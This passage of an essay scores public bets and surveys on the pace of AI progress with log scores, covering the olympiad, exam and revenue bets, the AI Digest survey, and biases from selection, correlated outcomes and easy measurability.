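| Barnett, summer 2022 | Two milestones met by 2026 | 50% | log₂ 0.50 = −1.00 |
| Barnett, summer 2022 | Two milestones met by 2030 | 75% | log₂ 0.75 = −0.42 |
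| Metaculus, on Alexander's bet | No image model succeeded in 2023 | 10% | log₂ 0.10 = −3.32 |
| Caplan, if he loses | AI gets A's on five of six midterms | 11% | log₂ 0.11 = −3.18 |
| Ellen, revised, if he loses | No crash by the end of 2026 | 87.5% | log₂ 0.875 = −0.19 |
| Abramovitch, if he wins | No crash by the end of 2026 | 96% | log₂ 0.96 = −0.06 |

Yudkowsky finished one bit ahead of Christiano on the gold medal, the margin they had agreed in advance. An uninformed forecast of 50% would have scored −1, better than either of theirs. Christiano's two forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* total −3.70, compared with −2.00 for a forecast of 50% on both. If a judge accepted AlphaProof's 2024 solution to a hard problem, which took longer than contestants are allowed, the second forecast would score −4.64 instead of −0.06.

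Barnett lost the 2030 bet, but he had expected to lose, so his log score was fairly good and the loss shouldn't have destroyed his credibility. The Barnett and Besiroglu post includes a later comment, written when he was worried that it would, in which he said he "never had a very high credence on winning".

For everyone else the odds give only a bound. Suppose the yes side's break-even probability is *b*. The yes side must have given the event at least *b*, and the no side at most *b*. If the event happens, the yes side scores log₂ *b* or better and the no side scores log₂ *b* or worse:

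- **Besiroglu against Litt:** *b* is 25%, so Besiroglu scored −2 or better and Litt −2 or worse. If Litt was 90% sure that AI would fall short, he scored −3.32.
- **Alexander against Vitor:** *b* is 50%, so the dividing line is −1.
- **Helm-Burger against Barnett and Besiroglu:** *b* is 75%, so the dividing line is −0.42.

When the event doesn't happen, the line is log₂ (1 − *b*), and the no side scores above it. Levy therefore scored −1 or better in 1978. Assuming the parties cared only about the money, a bet shows which of them scored higher but not the size of the difference, which calibration depends on.

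### Why the record is too small

The yes side won all seven bets in a row. If each bet had been a fair coin toss, the chance of that would have been 1 in 128. But even if the bets were independent, a side with a 65% chance of winning each one would win all seven about 5% of the time, so the record isn't enough to distinguish a 65% chance from a 95% chance.

Measuring calibration takes far more data than the settled bets provide. If two forecasters each say 70% every time, and one is right 70% of the time and the other 80%, it would take about 84 independent forecasts before that gap was twice the typical random error.

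The seven bets aren't independent. The gold medals of July 2025 met the terms of both olympiad bets and both versions of Barnett and Besiroglu's bet, where they would have been the second milestone. Barnett or Besiroglu was a party to four of the seven. All seven depended on the same language and image models improving quickly, with the same few companies paying for it. One reader was willing to take Barnett and Besiroglu's 2030 bet but wanted it cancelled if the major labs deliberately slowed down, because he didn't want to bet on that as well.

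Suppose that in 2021 fast and slow progress were equally likely. The yes side would have a 90% chance of winning each bet if progress was fast, and a 10% chance if it was slow. Each bet on its own would be even, but the chance of seven wins would be about 0.5 × 0.9⁷, or 24%, compared with less than 1% if the bets were independent. Seven wins would be strong evidence that progress had been fast, but very weak evidence about whether the winners could have known it would be.

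Early settlement can also bias the record toward the yes side, because the yes side can win at any time while the no side usually has to wait until the deadline. Suppose people make ten ten-year bets and the yes side will win five of them, one every two years. After five years, the yes side would have won two bets and the no side none. The current record has this problem, since Kapor can't beat Kurzweil until the end of 2029 and Moll can't win until 2034.

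One way to correct for this bias is to count only bets whose deadlines have passed. Since 2021, that leaves Christiano's, Tomás B.'s and Alexander's, and the yes side won or would have won all three. So the bias doesn't account for the pattern, but three bets, two of which depended on the same olympiad, are too few to establish a track record.

### Who bets, and which bets people hear about

A public offer to bet attracts the people who disagree with it most. Only Tomás B. took Barnett and Besiroglu's offer at even odds. He admitted that he should probably take this into account, but wrote that he still "foolishly" thought he would win. His worry was reasonable, because if a thousand readers make independent guesses and only the one with the most extreme guess bets, that reader has probably overestimated the pace of progress. In this case the extreme guess was right, and the many readers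 who also expected fast progress but didn't bet left no record.

Selection also affects the records of people who bet no. Caplan's long winning streak came largely from finding people who would bet against the status quo at even odds. He took the same approach when he bet on AI exam performance, and within three months he had changed his mind about who would win because of GPT-4.

Some bets also get much more attention than others. The Guardian's *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023) covered Caplan's midterms because he had never lost a bet and now looked likely to lose one. The Guardian would not have run the story if GPT-4 had received another D. Even the basic facts of the bets with Vassar and Knoop are hard to establish. There are probably other small bets that the parties settled by email and never mentioned again, and no one knows which side won more of those.

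### People change sides

In April 2022 Barnett and Besiroglu bet against fast progress. By January 2023 Barnett was betting on it against Caplan, and in 2025 Besiroglu bet on it against Litt. Besiroglu has two losses and a win, but that record is almost no evidence of his judgment, because he held opposite views when he lost and when he won. Yudkowsky has one loss and one win. He lost when he bet against a program in 2016. He won in 2025 because, although he and Christiano had both thought another program was unlikely to succeed, he had given it a higher chance.

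The results are better used to judge positions than people. The position that "benchmark scores will rise slowly", for example, did badly whoever held it.

A bettor can switch sides without changing his mind much. In a comment on the 2022 offer, Barnett explained that his "fundamental model" was the same as before, although current systems had impressed him. His median date for AI to transform human life was still 2047 because he allowed for long delays, but he thought the single most likely year was around 2034. People could call him a skeptic or a proponent depending on which date they quoted.

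Vassar asked Kelvin by email how to turn "winning these sorts of bets into people actually updating". Kelvin sensibly suggested getting people to state their views before the result. He also said in advance that if he lost, he would conclude that superintelligence was further away and that progress depended more on better search methods than on bigger models. Very few of the other bettors said beforehand what they would learn from losing.

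### Larger samples of forecasts

Surveys avoid some of these problems because every participant answers the same questions and doesn't need to find an opponent. Epoch AI analyzed a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
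| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

On benchmarks, these forecasters were nearly exact on two, too low on two and too high on one, so they did not consistently underestimate progress. They did much worse on revenue, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that would have given only $19.2 billion.

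They also gave probabilities for whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three of these ratings, which were the only ones it kept. The log scores are −0.74, −0.62 and −1.74, for a total of −3.10, slightly worse than the −3.00 from forecasting 50% for all three. Most of the lost score came from underestimating how much models would help people with little training make dangerous weapons.

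The participants were an unusual group. Most followed AI Digest, a site that explains AI trends, and half of the participants expected machines to beat people at every job by 2030. Those who expected this to happen later did slightly better overall, though the difference could be due to chance.

Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, took the same survey and came third. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she reported being too optimistic on every benchmark except FrontierMath, where o3 raised the record from 2% to 24% about a week after she submitted her forecast. She expected $17 billion in revenue, but by her figures the result was $30.5 billion. Enthusiasts are usually accused of the opposite errors, underestimating benchmarks and overestimating usefulness.

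Cotra listed five things that AI probably wouldn't be able to do by the end of 2026 and expected to be right about four of them. One was to write, from scratch, a paper that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal could publish. OpenAI's unit-distance result had proved that forecast wrong by May. But someone who is 80% sure should be wrong one time in five, so that miss alone doesn't show that she was badly calibrated.

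Todd found a stronger bias toward expecting slow progress in a different group. In August 2025 he joined a forecasting panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most other panelists' forecasts. The score was 94% by September. The AI Digest group had predicted 40% by the end of 2025. The two groups' forecasts for the same test differed by far more than the progress they expected in a year, so it is too simple to say that forecasters underestimate benchmark scores.

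Todd blamed part of his error on how benchmark scores rise. A jump from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, but people tend to expect a score of 10% to rise only to 12%. He was also unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one.

AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027, for a score of log₂ 0.07 = −3.84, which is worse than Christiano's on the olympiad. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few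 who predicted this progress, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

Company leaders made the opposite mistake and expected progress too soon, though the error is small under Todd's rule that their "six months" means six to 18. Amodei's claim about code fares better under that rule than Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human, which he has moved from 2025 to 2027. *2025 in AI predictions* records the same mistake by a social media user, who expected a score of 75% on a very hard exam by the end of 2025, when the best score was 37.2%.

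The samples therefore only partly match the bets. Superforecasters and the public underestimated how fast AI's abilities would improve, as did most skeptics who have bet since 2021, while some leaders overestimated it. But the AI Digest group was about right on benchmarks, and nearly every group underestimated revenue growth. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely rapid progress, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. But Todd reported that events overall had moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

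### Do bets favor what is easy to measure?

Skeptics can reply that these results are beside the point because the bets leave out most of what makes a worker useful. A bet needs a test that a third party can mark, so people bet on exams and puzzles. A commenter on *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* predicted in 2023 that AI would soon be extremely good at mathematics while being "generally incompetent at most real world tasks". He argued that skills that seem to require general intelligence in people often turn out to be separable from it.

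The simplest version of the reply fails because a clear test makes a bet possible but doesn't determine who wins. The no side won nearly all the early bets on chess and Go, even though both are among the easiest things to score.

Developers now train models by letting them attempt problems and rewarding correct answers, which works best when a computer can check the answer. A checkable answer also makes a task easy to bet on. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* recounts that people in the industry hoped this training would carry over to messier work. But during 2025, models became much better at mathematics, logic and coding without improving similarly elsewhere.

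Some of the yes side's wins fit this explanation well. The olympiad has definite answers and a marking scheme, and a computer can check many of the proofs that led Litt to concede. Others fit less well, since Caplan graded economics essays by hand and people had to judge whether the fox in Alexander's pictures was wearing lipstick. Labs also can't train a model directly on revenue, yet revenue grew faster than nearly everyone expected, and Ellen, the skeptic who bet on low revenue, is losing.

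Outside the bets, skeptics have a stronger case. Todd notes that most forecasters, including him, expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and they were right. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) compares predictions made by the same people. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, wrote a detailed forecast of 2026 five years in advance. He correctly expected chatbots to turn into agents and was close on the size of the largest training runs. But he expected AI propaganda to surge and the internet to split into separate ideological worlds, which mostly didn't happen.

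The fairest test among the bets is Barnett and Besiroglu's list, because the same two people chose all seven milestones on the same day. AI has clearly met the two with the simplest scores, the MATH benchmark and the olympiad. It doesn't appear to have met either of the physical ones, the dishwashing robot and the nearly faultless self-driving car. This fits the skeptics' reply, but physical tasks aren't only harder to measure than mathematics. They also need hardware, which limits how quickly a robot can practice.
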